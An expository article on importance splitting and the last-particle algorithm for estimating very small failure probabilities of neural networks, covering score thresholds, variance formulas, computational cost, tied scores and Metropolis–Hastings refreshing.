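# Importance splitting for very small failure probabilities in neural networks, and how the estimate changes with the score threshold

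## Rare failures, scores and thresholds

Importance splitting is a sampling method for estimating very small probabilities. It moves a population of samples through rising levels of a score and multiplies the fractions that reach each new level. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published the idea in 1951, in work on particles passing through matter, and statisticians also call it multilevel splitting or subset simulation. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted it to estimate how often a trained neural network fails when failures are too rare for ordinary testing to find.

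Interest in such small probabilities comes mostly from the scale of use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model answering a million queries a day, each with a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful output, will produce about one harmful output a day on average. A million queries a day is now a light load. OpenAI has over a billion users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each sent one message a day, even a failure rate of one in a billion would mean about one failure a day. Yet a developer who tries ten thousand prompts before release has only about a 1% chance of seeing a 10⁻⁶ failure even once. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, likewise note that behaviour developers never observed in testing can become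 prominent after release.

Estimating a network's failure rate is useful when proving that the rate is zero is impractical. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Training is unlikely to make such a network perfectly robust, and a network big enough to be useful is probably too big for a formal proof. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to sell the car, and a failure rate that it can compare with an acceptable level of risk helps more with that decision than knowing only that some failing input exists.

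### An image classifier under pixel noise

An image classifier is the simplest case to work with. It takes pixel values and returns one number per class, called a logit, and its prediction is the class with the highest logit. If we add random noise to one image that the network labels correctly, say a handwritten 7 of 28 × 28 pixels, how likely is the prediction to change?

To make the question exact, an analyst must first choose an input model, the assumed probability distribution of the inputs. Here, each of the 784 pixel values changes independently by an amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. X denotes an image drawn this way.

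The next ingredient is a score, a number that grows as the behaviour of interest gets closer. Webb and colleagues use the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit:

$$S(x) = \max_{i \neq c} z_i(x) - z_c(x),$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$ and $c$ is the correct class. Suppose the clean image gets a logit of 9.1 for "7" and its best wrong class, "1", gets 4.3. The score is then −4.8. If some noisy version gets 6.0 for "7" and 6.4 for "1", its score is 0.4 and the network has misread it.

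The threshold γ is the score above which the event counts as having happened. For misclassification γ = 0. The failure probability is the chance that the score of a random input exceeds the threshold:

$$p(\gamma) = P(S(X) > \gamma) = \int \mathbf{1}\{S(x) > \gamma\}\, f(x)\, dx,$$

where $f$ is the density of the input model and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (Webb and colleagues write ≥ where this formula has >. The two agree unless the score has a positive chance of landing exactly on the threshold.)

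The threshold γ can also be nonzero. At γ = −2, the event also includes near misses, where a wrong class's logit is within 2 of the correct class's. At γ = 2, it includes only confident mistakes. With the network and noise fixed, raising γ never adds inputs to the event, so p(γ) never increases.

"Correct class" can mean the true label, as in *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), or the network's prediction on the clean image, as in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025). The two definitions agree for the 7 above, but they give very different failure probabilities for an image that the network misclassifies even without noise.

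A useful score may also be hard to find. Logits provide one in classification, but *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes learning rare-event geometry from data, points to a case with no natural score: the chance per turn that a chatbot violates its safety policy when a given fraction of its users are trying to make it do so. A yes-or-no label would be enough to define the failure probability, but it would not provide the intermediate levels that splitting needs.

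The failure probability also depends on the input model. In the example, p(0) is for one image under one kind of noise, so Zhao calls it a local measure. Averaging it over many images gives a global measure. Neither can be used directly to calculate failures per day, because cameras and users don't supply independent uniform pixel noise. That calculation needs an input model that resembles the inputs the deployed system will receive. Zhao adds that safety is a property of the whole system, including its fail-safes and human oversight, so the network's failure rate is only one part of assessing it.

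### The cost of plain sampling

Crude Monte Carlo is the obvious way to estimate p(γ): draw n independent inputs from the input model, run the network on each, and take the fraction whose score exceeds γ. On average the answer is exactly right. The trouble is its spread. Each sample is a coin flip with probability p of success, so the estimate has variance p(1 − p)/n, and dividing the standard deviation by p gives the relative standard error:

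$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

When the failure probability p is small, the relative standard error of a plain Monte Carlo estimate from n samples is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 observed failures, whatever the value of p. That means about 10⁸ samples at p = 10⁻⁶ and about 10¹¹ at p = 10⁻⁹.

With far fewer than 1/p samples, where p is the failure probability, the estimate is usually zero. At p = 10⁻⁶, a run of 100,000 samples has a 90% chance of containing no failures. One failure gives an estimate of 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too high, and more failures raise it further. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) counts an estimate of zero as a substantial error, because errors here have to be judged relative to the size of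 p.

A run without failures still puts an upper bound on the failure probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which no patient suffered the harm in question. For a network, a million samples without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, or three failures a day at a million queries a day. Bounding the rate below one in a billion would take three billion samples without a failure.

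Crude Monte Carlo can be manageable for a tiny network. Webb and colleagues tested a six-input network that judges whether two cars will collide, against 500 properties, of which formal verification had shown that 172 could fail. They drew 10¹⁰ samples per property, which took about three minutes a run. Crude Monte Carlo found no failing input for 8 of the 172, while splitting found one for all of them. By the rule of three, the failure rates for those eight probably lie below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so crude Monte Carlo missed them because it drew too few samples, not because the sampling was faulty.

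Sampling takes longer on larger networks. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, which is small today, the same researchers needed about an hour for five million samples. At that speed, estimating p to 10% accuracy for one image and one noise level would take 20 hours for p = 10⁻⁶ and more than two years for p = 10⁻⁹. Faster hardware shortens these times only in proportion to its speed, and the number of samples needed depends steeply on the threshold γ. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, studied Gaussian inputs to piecewise linear models, a class that includes many standard networks. In that setting, the failure probability shrinks exponentially as γ rises, so the number of samples that crude Monte Carlo needs grows exponentially.

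The best-known remedy is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, with density q, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change by weighting each failure by f(x)/q(x). Suppose the input is a single standard normal number and failure means exceeding 5, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If we draw from a normal distribution centred on 5, half the samples are failures, each with a tiny weight, and a few thousand samples give a good estimate. A poor choice of q can make the estimate badly wrong. If inputs below −5 also fail, the true probability doubles, but samples centred on 5 will practically never land there. Almost every run will give about half the true probability, with little variation between runs, and in the rare run that does reach the other region, a single sample will carry a weight above 10¹⁶. Bai and colleagues warn about failure regions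 in separate pieces like these, and search for all the pieces before choosing q. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) notes that it is easy to find examples in which a plausible-looking q does much worse than crude Monte Carlo. The ideal q is the input model restricted to the failures, but normalising that density requires p, the probability we are trying to estimate. Importance sampling also scales poorly with dimension. With 784 pixels, the weight is a product of 784 ratios, so small mismatches compound. Webb and colleagues gave this poor scaling as a reason to use splitting instead.

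### Random inputs and random outputs

The image classifier's only source of randomness is its input, so the same noisy 7 always produces the same logits. A language model usually has a second source, because it generates its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from a distribution that it computes. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmless response on one run and a harmful response on another.

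Research on rare failures in language models tends to study one source of randomness, either the choice of prompt or the sampling of tokens, and hold the other fixed. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, draw prompts at random and have the model always emit its most probable token, so only the input is random, as with the image classifier. Dorman and colleagues fix the prompt and study the distribution of completions, as do Angell and colleagues, who show that testing one answer per prompt can miss many failures. They put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always took the most probable token. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful response.

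The formula p(γ) = P(S > γ) covers both settings, provided one specifies what is random. But systems with the same failure probability can behave very differently. Suppose one model always fails on one prompt in a million, while another fails with probability 10⁻⁶ on every prompt. Both have a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ over typical traffic. Anyone who finds a bad prompt for the first model can reproduce the failure at will and post the prompt online. The second model has no such prompt, so getting a failure takes about a million attempts on average. Real models lie somewhere in between. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to another.

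### Chance and adversaries

An attacker chooses inputs rather than sampling them from the input model. Zhao lists three questions that researchers ask in the adversarial case, none of which involves a probability: whether any input within a given distance of the image fails, how far the nearest failing input is from the image, and which input within the given distance is worst.

The gap between the random and the adversarial case is easiest to see for a linear classifier with two classes. Let the clean image lie at distance r from the decision boundary, the surface where the two classes tie. An attacker crosses the boundary by moving the image a distance r straight towards it. Random noise is spread over all d input dimensions, so only about 1/√d of its length points towards the boundary. The noise therefore typically has to be about √d times as long as the attacker's step to reach the boundary,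 or 28 times as long for a 28 × 28 image. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derived the √d scaling for linear classifiers and found that the predicted bounds also held for modern deep image classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) had earlier extended the relation between random and adversarial noise to nonlinear classifiers in general.

The same geometry produces the tiny probabilities. If each pixel receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the component of the noise towards the boundary is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The linear classifier therefore fails with probability Φ(−r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When r = 6σ, this is about one in a billion. The noise as a whole has a length of about 28σ, nearly five times the distance to the boundary. It almost never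 fools the classifier, even though it moves the image much further than the attacker, who always succeeds.

A very small p(0) is not evidence that a network is safe from attack. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss failing inputs that an attacker could use, because those inputs may lie in a region whose probability is exactly zero or too small for any practical estimate to detect. Across 229 models, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst perturbations an attack can find, also improved robustness to random noise. Training for robustness to random noise gave weaker protection against attacks.

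A statistical estimate can partly account for an adversary. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests treating a red team, a group that tries to make a system fail, as an input model. The failure probability is then the chance that the red team's method produces a catastrophic input, which can be positive even if the team has never found one. This estimate applies only to that red team. Users may try inputs the team never considered or search with more resources. Wu and Hilton say they study rare outputs because this kind of shift can make a rare failure much more likely.

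## How splitting builds a small probability from larger ones

Crude Monte Carlo has to wait for the failure itself to turn up, whereas importance splitting waits only for much commoner events. It uses levels, which are intermediate values of the score that rise to the threshold:

$$-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_m = \gamma.$$

An input that scores above L₂ also scores above L₁, so the chance of passing the threshold is the chance of passing the first level, times the chance of passing the second given that the input has passed the first, and so on:

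$$p(\gamma) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P\big(S(X) > L_j \,\big|\, S(X) > L_{j-1}\big).$$

The formula is exact wherever we put the levels. A probability of 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine factors of 0.1, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate each factor well. For the noisy 7, whose clean version scores −4.8, the first factor might be the chance that noise raises the score above −4, and the second might be the chance that an image scoring above −4 also scores above −3.2.

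Estimating each factor after the first requires inputs drawn from the input model restricted to scores above some level. Sampling these from scratch would mean discarding nearly every draw, which is the original problem. Splitting instead reuses the inputs that already scored above that level.

### A run with fixed levels

Guyader (2016), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, illustrates the method with six particles, the samples that a run keeps and updates. The algorithm draws six inputs from the input model, and three score above L₁, so it estimates the first factor as 3/6. Those three are already valid samples from the restricted distribution, but if the run continued with only them, it would soon have none left. The algorithm therefore replaces each of the other three with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.

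A copy identical to its original adds no information, so the algorithm moves the particles at random and rejects any move that would take one to L₁ or below. All six particles therefore remain above L₁. Four of them score above L₂, which gives a second factor of 4/6. If the next level were the threshold and two of six particles passed it, the estimate would be 3/6 × 4/6 × 2/6 = 1/9.

Kahn and Harris didn't need to refresh copied particles in 1951, because two copies of a particle halfway through a shield would have different collisions from then on and end up in different places. A noisy image doesn't change over time, so its copy would stay identical unless it was refreshed. In 2001, Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced a version of splitting for fixed inputs, to compute failure probabilities in engineering. They called it subset simulation and didn't connect it with splitting, which is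 why researchers on rare events didn't cite it afterwards, according to Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011) in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities*.

### Letting the particles set the levels

Where should the levels go? Write $p_j$ for the j-th factor. With N particles, the estimate of each factor is a crude Monte Carlo estimate with relative variance $(1-p_j)/(Np_j)$. If the estimates are independent and N is large, these relative variances add up:

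$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1-p_j}{p_j}.$$

For a given product and number of levels, the sum is smallest when all the factors are equal. For example, two factors of 0.1 contribute 9 + 9 = 18 to the sum, while factors of 0.5 and 0.02, which have the same product, contribute 1 + 49 = 50.

But to space levels evenly in probability, an analyst would have to know how quickly the probability falls as the score rises, and that is what the run is supposed to find out. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, proposed an adaptive method for cases where nobody knows enough about the system to place the levels in advance. In the form that keeps a fraction ρ of the particles at each level, it works as follows:

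1. Draw N particles from the input model, and start the running estimate at 1.
2. Rank the particles by score.
3. Set the next level so that a fraction ρ of the particles lie above it. If that level would be higher than γ, use γ instead.
4. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of particles above the level. If the level is γ, stop.
5. Drop the particles that are not above the level, and replace each with a copy of a random survivor.
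6. Refresh the particles, keeping them above the level, and go back to step 2.

Suppose we run this on the noisy 7 with N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1. The best 100 images score above −3.6, so −3.6 becomes the first level. After copying and refreshing, the best 100 of the new thousand score above −2.4, which becomes the second level. The next two levels are −1.3 and −0.4. In the population above −0.4, 240 images score above the threshold of 0. This is more than 100, so the run stops with an estimate of 0.1⁴ × 0.24 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst can also look at the 240 misread images.

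Webb and colleagues use almost the same procedure for neural networks. At each level they draw a whole new population of N particles from the survivors, with replacement, and refresh every particle, including those that were already above the level.

Adaptive levels cost almost nothing in accuracy. Guyader reports a proof that, as N grows, their variance approaches that of fixed levels placed with perfect foresight. For factors of ρ, the sum above gives a relative variance of about

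$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{(1-\rho)\,\log p}{\rho\,\log \rho},$$

where log is the natural logarithm, here and below. Some adaptive versions also have a bias, because the same particles both choose the level and measure the fraction above it. The bias is of order 1/N, which is small next to a random error of order 1/√N. It can also be removed completely. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*, considered a version that takes the k-th lowest score as the level, replaces the k lowest particles and multiplies by 1 − k/N. They proved that, with perfect refreshing and no ties, its estimate is right on average for every k.

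### The last-particle algorithm

Setting k = 1 gives the last-particle algorithm, which Guyader and colleagues published in 2011. Each step sets the level to the lowest score in the population, removes the particle with that score, copies one of the other N − 1 particles at random, and refreshes only that copy. The algorithm stops once the lowest score is above γ.

Since N − 1 of the N particles survive each step, each step multiplies the running estimate by 1 − 1/N. After K replacements the estimate is

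$$\hat p = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{K}.$$

At the end of a run, the analyst needs only K, the number of replacements it took to clear the threshold. With 100 particles and K = 1,000, the estimated probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵.

Moving up by one particle at a time looks laborious, but it makes the statistics of the method unusually simple. Write p(L) for the probability that a random input scores above L. Guyader and colleagues assume that refreshing is ideal, so that each new particle is an independent draw from the input model restricted to scores above the current level, and that the score has a continuous distribution, so that ties never happen. Under those assumptions they prove that the values

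$$-\log p(L_1),\; -\log p(L_2),\; -\log p(L_3),\;\dots$$

at successive levels are the arrival times of a Poisson process of rate N. A Poisson process is the standard model of events that occur at random at a constant average rate, such as clicks of a Geiger counter. At rate N, the gaps between events are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/N.

The proof is short. Take one random input X and ask what fraction of inputs would score higher than it does. That fraction is p(S(X)), and for a continuous score it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, for the same reason that a randomly chosen pupil is equally likely to have any rank in the class. Let T = −log p(S(X)). Then

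$$P(T > t) = P\big(p(S(X)) < e^{-t}\big) = e^{-t},$$

so T has an exponential distribution with mean 1. On this scale the N particles are N independent exponential variables, and the smallest of N such variables is exponential with mean 1/N. That is the first gap.

For the next gap, the proof uses the memoryless property of exponential variables. Given that a particle's T exceeds the new level, the excess is again exponential with mean 1. This holds for the N − 1 survivors and for the replacement, which ideal refreshing draws from above the level. The N excesses are again independent exponential variables, so the same argument applies to the next gap and to each one after it.

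K counts the arrivals up to −log p(γ), so it follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = N log(1/p), where p is short for p(γ). For any number z, a Poisson variable with mean λ satisfies E[zᴷ] = exp(λ(z − 1)). Putting z = 1 − 1/N gives

$$E[\hat p] = e^{-\lambda/N} = p,$$

so the estimate is unbiased for any number of particles from two upwards. Putting z = (1 − 1/N)² gives the second moment, and from it the relative variance:

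$$E[\hat p^{\,2}] = p^2\,p^{-1/N}, \qquad \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = p^{-1/N} - 1 \approx \frac{\log(1/p)}{N}.$$

These formulas don't depend on the network, the number of pixels or the units of the score. Replacing the score with any strictly increasing function of it would leave K unchanged. The network still matters in practice, because it affects how hard it is to refresh a particle properly.

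Unbiased doesn't mean accurate. With N = 2 and p = 10⁻⁹, the average over many runs would be exactly right, but K would typically be about 41 and the estimate about 2⁻⁴¹, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹³. That is some two thousand times too low, and rare runs with far larger estimates make up the average. With more particles the distribution of p̂ settles into a roughly log-normal shape, and Guyader and colleagues derive an approximate 95% confidence interval from it:

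$$\hat p\,\exp\!\left(\pm 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\hat p)}{N}}\right).$$

For an estimate of 10⁻⁹, a hundred particles give an interval from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is narrow enough for anyone who needs only the order of magnitude.

Guyader and colleagues tested the theory on a problem with a known answer. A detector treats a file as watermarked if the file's correlation with a secret direction is above 0.95 in absolute value. For random vectors in 20 dimensions, the chance of this is 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹. They ran the algorithm 100 times at each of several population sizes, applying 20 random moves to each replacement. The spread of the estimates matched the formula even with 10 particles. An earlier adaptive version with ρ = 0.75 needed at least 500 particles before its spread matched its own formula, which holds only for large populations. They acknowledge that the test was easy because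 the problem is very regular, and they expect a small number of moves to do worse on some other problems.

### What an estimate of one in a billion costs

A relative error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01. For p = 10⁻⁹, log(1/p) is 20.7, and solving p^(−1/N) − 1 = 0.01 gives about 2,080 particles. The expected number of replacements is N log(1/p), or about 43,000. With ρ = 0.1 there are nine levels, each contributing 9 to the sum in the variance formula, so the relative variance is 81/N, which equals 0.01 when N is 8,100.

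In these counts, each replacement is a single perfect draw. In a real run, each replacement is a copy refreshed by a series of small moves, and each move needs a call to the network to check the new score. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) used 40 moves per replacement on handwritten digits. The table uses that figure, on the assumption that only the copies are refreshed.

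| Method | Particles | Replacements | Rounds of refreshing, one after another | Network calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | none | none | none | 10¹¹ |
| Splitting, ρ = 0.1 | 8,100 | 58,000 | 8 | 2.3 million |
| Splitting, ρ = 0.5 | 2,990 | 43,000 | 29 | 1.7 million |
| Last-particle | 2,080 | 43,000 | 43,000 | 1.7 million |

Crude Monte Carlo needs more than 40,000 times as much computation as any of these versions. The ratio grows as p shrinks. Going from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ multiplies the computation by 1,000 for crude Monte Carlo and by 2.25 for the last-particle algorithm, whose computation at a fixed relative error is proportional to (log p)². When failures are common, splitting takes more computation than crude Monte Carlo. With 40 moves per replacement, the two methods take the same amount at p of about 4 × 10⁻⁴. Guyader and colleagues, who also count the work of keeping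 the particles sorted, put the crossover near 10⁻⁴ in an example with 200 particles.

Forty moves may be too few. Webb and colleagues used a different kind of move on handwritten digits and needed 250 moves for acceptable accuracy and 1,000 for high accuracy. A thousand moves would raise the last-particle total to 43 million calls, still about 2,300 times fewer than crude Monte Carlo needs.

Bréhier and colleagues proved that, for large N, replacing one particle per step is the best choice of k for both variance and computation. The table suggests that this advantage matters little on modern hardware. A graphics processor can evaluate thousands of images at once, but the last-particle algorithm must finish each replacement before starting the next, so its 1.7 million calls run almost entirely one by one. With ρ = 0.5 the total is about the same, but the calls come in 29 × 40 = 1,160 large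 batches. Tit and colleagues list the algorithm's sequential execution as a limitation and work around it by processing several images at the same time. Replacing 1% of the particles per step would also help a great deal, and by the variance formula for adaptive levels it would raise the variance by only about half a percent.

The theory favours a high ρ, but this preference may not hold for real networks. A higher ρ means more levels, and errors can build up because each level adds another round of imperfect refreshing. Webb and colleagues compared ρ = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 on their six-input collision network, using failures common enough for crude Monte Carlo to give a reliable answer. They adopted ρ = 0.1 because it had the smallest bias, although in theory it has the highest variance of the three. Changing the number of particles between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference, which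 suggests that random error from a small population wasn't the main problem in this test.

Bréhier and colleagues call the assumption of ideal refreshing a severe limitation in practice, and describe the idealised results as the best performance the algorithm could reach. The particle counts above are therefore best read as minimums. If some particles above a level are more likely than others to get further, and refreshing doesn't mix them well enough to even this out, the variance will be higher than the formulas predict.

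### Tied scores

The other assumption, that scores never tie, fails more often than one might expect. A score that counts something, such as the number of banned words in a response, can only be a whole number. A classifier's output probability can round to exactly 1 for many different images. Some scores have a minimum that a large share of inputs reach.

Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, worked out how ties affect the last-particle algorithm. In one example, a simulated particle must reach one region before it falls into another. About 60% of the trajectories fail immediately and tie on the lowest score, and the true probability of success is 0.068. With N = 300 trajectories, about 181 start out tied. The correct factor for getting past the tie is the fraction above it, 0.40. But an algorithm that replaces the tied trajectories one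 at a time, multiplying by 299/300 for each, gets a factor of 0.55 and a final estimate of about 0.094. If replacements can land on the tied score, the algorithm has to replace many of them again, and the estimate is about 0.037. Adding trajectories doesn't correct either estimate, because both converge to the wrong value.

The simplest repair is to drop all r tied particles in one step and multiply by 1 − r/N. This is unbiased, but it can fail badly when very few inputs lie above the tie. If only one input in a thousand lies above it and N is 1,000, there is a good chance that no particle does, and the run then returns zero. Even if a few particles are above the tie, the next population consists of copies of those few, and making them different takes much more refreshing.

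Walter also gives a version that breaks ties at random. The algorithm assigns each particle an extra random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to rank particles with equal scores. This removes ties, so K again follows a Poisson distribution, and the variance formula and confidence interval are valid again. An analyst can use this version without knowing in advance whether ties will occur.

Allowing replacements to tie requires extra draws, since many replacements land on the tied score again. Walter tested this on a logic puzzle with 75 true-or-false variables and 325 conditions, scored by the number of conditions met. About 6 in 10²⁰ random assignments meet them all. The method took about 170 draws per particle, where a continuous score would have taken 44. With 1,000 particles, an estimator that corrects for the repeated values had a relative error of about 18%.

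No tie-breaking rule makes splitting useful with a yes-or-no score, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for everything else. Every particle that hasn't failed is tied at 0, and the product formula has a single factor. Dropping the tied particles gives 1 − r/N, the fraction of the original samples that failed, which is the crude Monte Carlo estimate. Breaking ties at random would produce many levels, but these would depend only on the random numbers and would bring no particle closer to failing.

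Ties at or above the threshold γ are harmless, because the run stops once it reaches γ. Bréhier and colleagues show that the score needs to be continuous only below γ, provided the event includes inputs that score exactly γ. A safety score that stays at its maximum for every clear violation therefore causes no problem if γ is that maximum.

### When the true probability is zero

An ideal run ends after finitely many steps if p is positive, however small, but never ends if p is zero. Suppose that no image within the allowed noise around the 7 scores above −0.3. The algorithm can still set a higher level at every step, because some tenth of the particles always scores highest. The levels might go −0.5, −0.4, −0.35, −0.32 and so on, approaching −0.3 and never reaching 0, while the running estimate shrinks by a factor of ten each time. The Poisson theorem leads to the same conclusion, since the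 expected number of replacements, N log(1/p), grows without limit as p goes to zero.

Neural networks often have properties that can never fail, including 328 of the 500 in the collision benchmark. Webb and colleagues therefore added a cut-off, P_min, below which they treat a failure probability as too small to matter. When the running estimate drops below P_min, the algorithm stops and returns zero. The running estimate can only fall, so the final estimate would also have been below P_min. When the algorithm returns zero, failures with a probability below P_min may still exist.

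The cut-off P_min can be very low because the number of levels grows only with log(1/P_min). In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set it to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Reaching that cut-off with ρ = 0.1 takes 109 levels, about twelve times as many as reaching 10⁻⁹. Tit and colleagues instead limit the number of replacements, choosing the limit to suit a pass-or-fail test.

Tied scores can prevent the running estimate from ever falling to its cut-off, P_min. In Webb and colleagues' algorithm, a particle that scores exactly at the level survives. If the score has a flat top below γ and all the particles end up on it, the next level is the same as the last, every particle survives, and the algorithm keeps multiplying the running estimate by 1, so the run never ends. Limiting the number of steps would end it, but the analyst should then report that the particles got stuck, since a stalled run is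 no evidence that p is below P_min.

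## Drawing new samples above a level

Ideal refreshing is not possible for a real neural network, because nobody can draw inputs directly from the input model restricted to scores above a level. The accuracy of an estimate therefore depends mostly on how well random moves approximate such draws.

If the survivors follow the restricted distribution, a copy of a randomly picked survivor follows it too. As Guyader and colleagues explain, however, the copy is not independent of the particle it came from. Random moves have to carry it away from its original without changing the distribution. These moves form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each point depends only on the one before. Users of Markov chains normally discard the early part, before the chain has settled into the right distribution, but *Bayesian updating and model class selection with Subset Simulation*, a 2015 paper, points out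 that splitting avoids this problem because every chain starts from that distribution.

### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

Metropolis–Hastings is the standard recipe for moves that leave a chosen distribution unchanged. From the current input x, the algorithm proposes a new input x′ from a density g(x′ | x), which might describe a small random step. It accepts the proposal with probability

$$A(x' \mid x) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{f(x')\,\mathbf{1}\{S(x')>L\}\;g(x \mid x')}{f(x)\;g(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

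and otherwise stays at x. The restricted density is f(x)/p(L) above the level L, but the unknown p(L) cancels from the ratio, so the algorithm can apply the rule without knowing it.

To see why the rule works, take two inputs x and x′ that both score above L. Moves carry probability from x to x′ at a rate proportional to

$$f(x)\,g(x' \mid x)\,A(x' \mid x) = \min\{f(x)\,g(x' \mid x),\; f(x')\,g(x \mid x')\}.$$

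Swapping x and x′ leaves the right-hand side the same, so equal amounts of probability flow in both directions. This property, called detailed balance, keeps the distribution unchanged.

For the noisy 7, Webb and colleagues propose a small uniform change to every pixel. The input model has constant density inside the box of allowed noise, and a step is as likely as its reverse, so the algorithm accepts the new image if it is inside the box and scores above L. If the level is −2.4, for example, it accepts a move from −2.0 down to −2.3. The moves don't favour higher scores, so the population's scores rise only because the algorithm drops the lowest-scoring particles.

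### The Gaussian proposal

When the input model is a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, Guyader and colleagues give a proposal that removes the densities from the rule altogether:

$$x' = \frac{x + s\,w}{\sqrt{1+s^2}},$$

where w is a new standard Gaussian vector and s sets the step size. Each coordinate of x + sw has variance 1 + s², and the division brings this back to 1. So x and x′ are both standard Gaussian vectors, with a correlation of 1/√(1 + s²) between matching coordinates. That description stays the same if we swap x and x′, which means the proposal already satisfies detailed balance for the input model.

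The algorithm then only has to check that S(x′) > L. If the check fails, the particle stays where it is, so no particle can leave the region above L. Moves between any two inputs in that region pass the check in both directions, so the flows between them still balance and the restricted distribution is unchanged.

The division by √(1 + s²) matters a great deal in high dimensions. Without it, a step with s = 0.3 in 784 dimensions would lengthen a typical noise vector from 28 to about 29.2. The Gaussian density falls so quickly with length that, even with no level to clear, Metropolis–Hastings would accept only about 3 in 100,000 such steps, compared with all of them when the division is included.

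Noise in images is often uniform rather than Gaussian. In their 2021 paper, Tit and colleagues handle this with a standard device from reliability engineering: keep the particles as Gaussian vectors G, and transform each one into an image just before scoring it. For a clean image x₀ and uniform noise of up to ε per pixel, the transformation is

$$X = x_0 + \varepsilon\,(2\Phi(G) - 1),$$

applied to each pixel separately. (The 2021 paper misprints Φ as Φ⁻¹.) Since Φ(G) is uniform between 0 and 1, the noise is uniform between −ε and ε. A Gaussian value of 1, for example, becomes a change of 0.68ε.

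For noise uniform over a ball of radius ε in n dimensions, the method draws n + 2 Gaussian values, divides the first n by the length of the whole vector, and multiplies by ε. For n = 1 this is Archimedes' result that a random point on a sphere has a uniformly distributed height. Here too, the Gaussian proposal still works, with the transformation applied before the score is computed.

### Step size and number of moves

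At s = 0 the copy never moves. A very large s makes each proposal a fresh draw from the input model, which lands above the level with probability p(L), so the algorithm reduces to crude Monte Carlo. Suppose one coordinate must stay above 5 and a particle is at 5.2. The algorithm accepts 96% of proposals with s = 0.1, 47% with s = 0.3 and 3% with s = 1. Since the room above a level usually shrinks as the level rises, a step size that works early in a run may be far too large later.

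Most implementations therefore tune the step size to the acceptance rate. Webb and colleagues aim for about 23%. They keep a separate step size for each particle, halving it when acceptance is too low and raising it by 2% when acceptance is too high. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) recommends between 30% and 50% for a related proposal, and warns that the best spread is hard to find and depends on the problem. A high acceptance rate doesn't show that the particles have moved far, because tiny steps are nearly always accepted.

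Smaller steps require a larger number of moves, t. *Moving Particles* (Walter, 2014) gives s = 0.3 and t = 20 as usual settings. If there were no level and the algorithm accepted all 20 moves, each coordinate would still have a correlation of 0.42 with its starting value. With only ten acceptances, the correlation would be 0.65. Such correlations can be acceptable, because the copy and its original only need to pass later levels independently. Twenty moves were enough in Guyader and colleagues' watermark test, but in a harder problem the same settings could leave families of near-identical particles.

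Near-identical particles tend to pass or fail the next level together, so they carry less information than the same number of independent ones. For subset simulation, Walter quotes a formula by Au and Beck that multiplies the ideal relative variance by 1 + c, where c measures the correlation within each chain. If c = 3, the run needs four times as many particles for the same accuracy.

If the levels and step sizes are fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased however few moves the algorithm makes, because every move preserves the restricted distribution. But a typical run can still give an estimate that is much too low, with rare, very high estimates from other runs raising the average. If the levels are chosen adaptively, moves that don't fully refresh the samples can bias the estimate.

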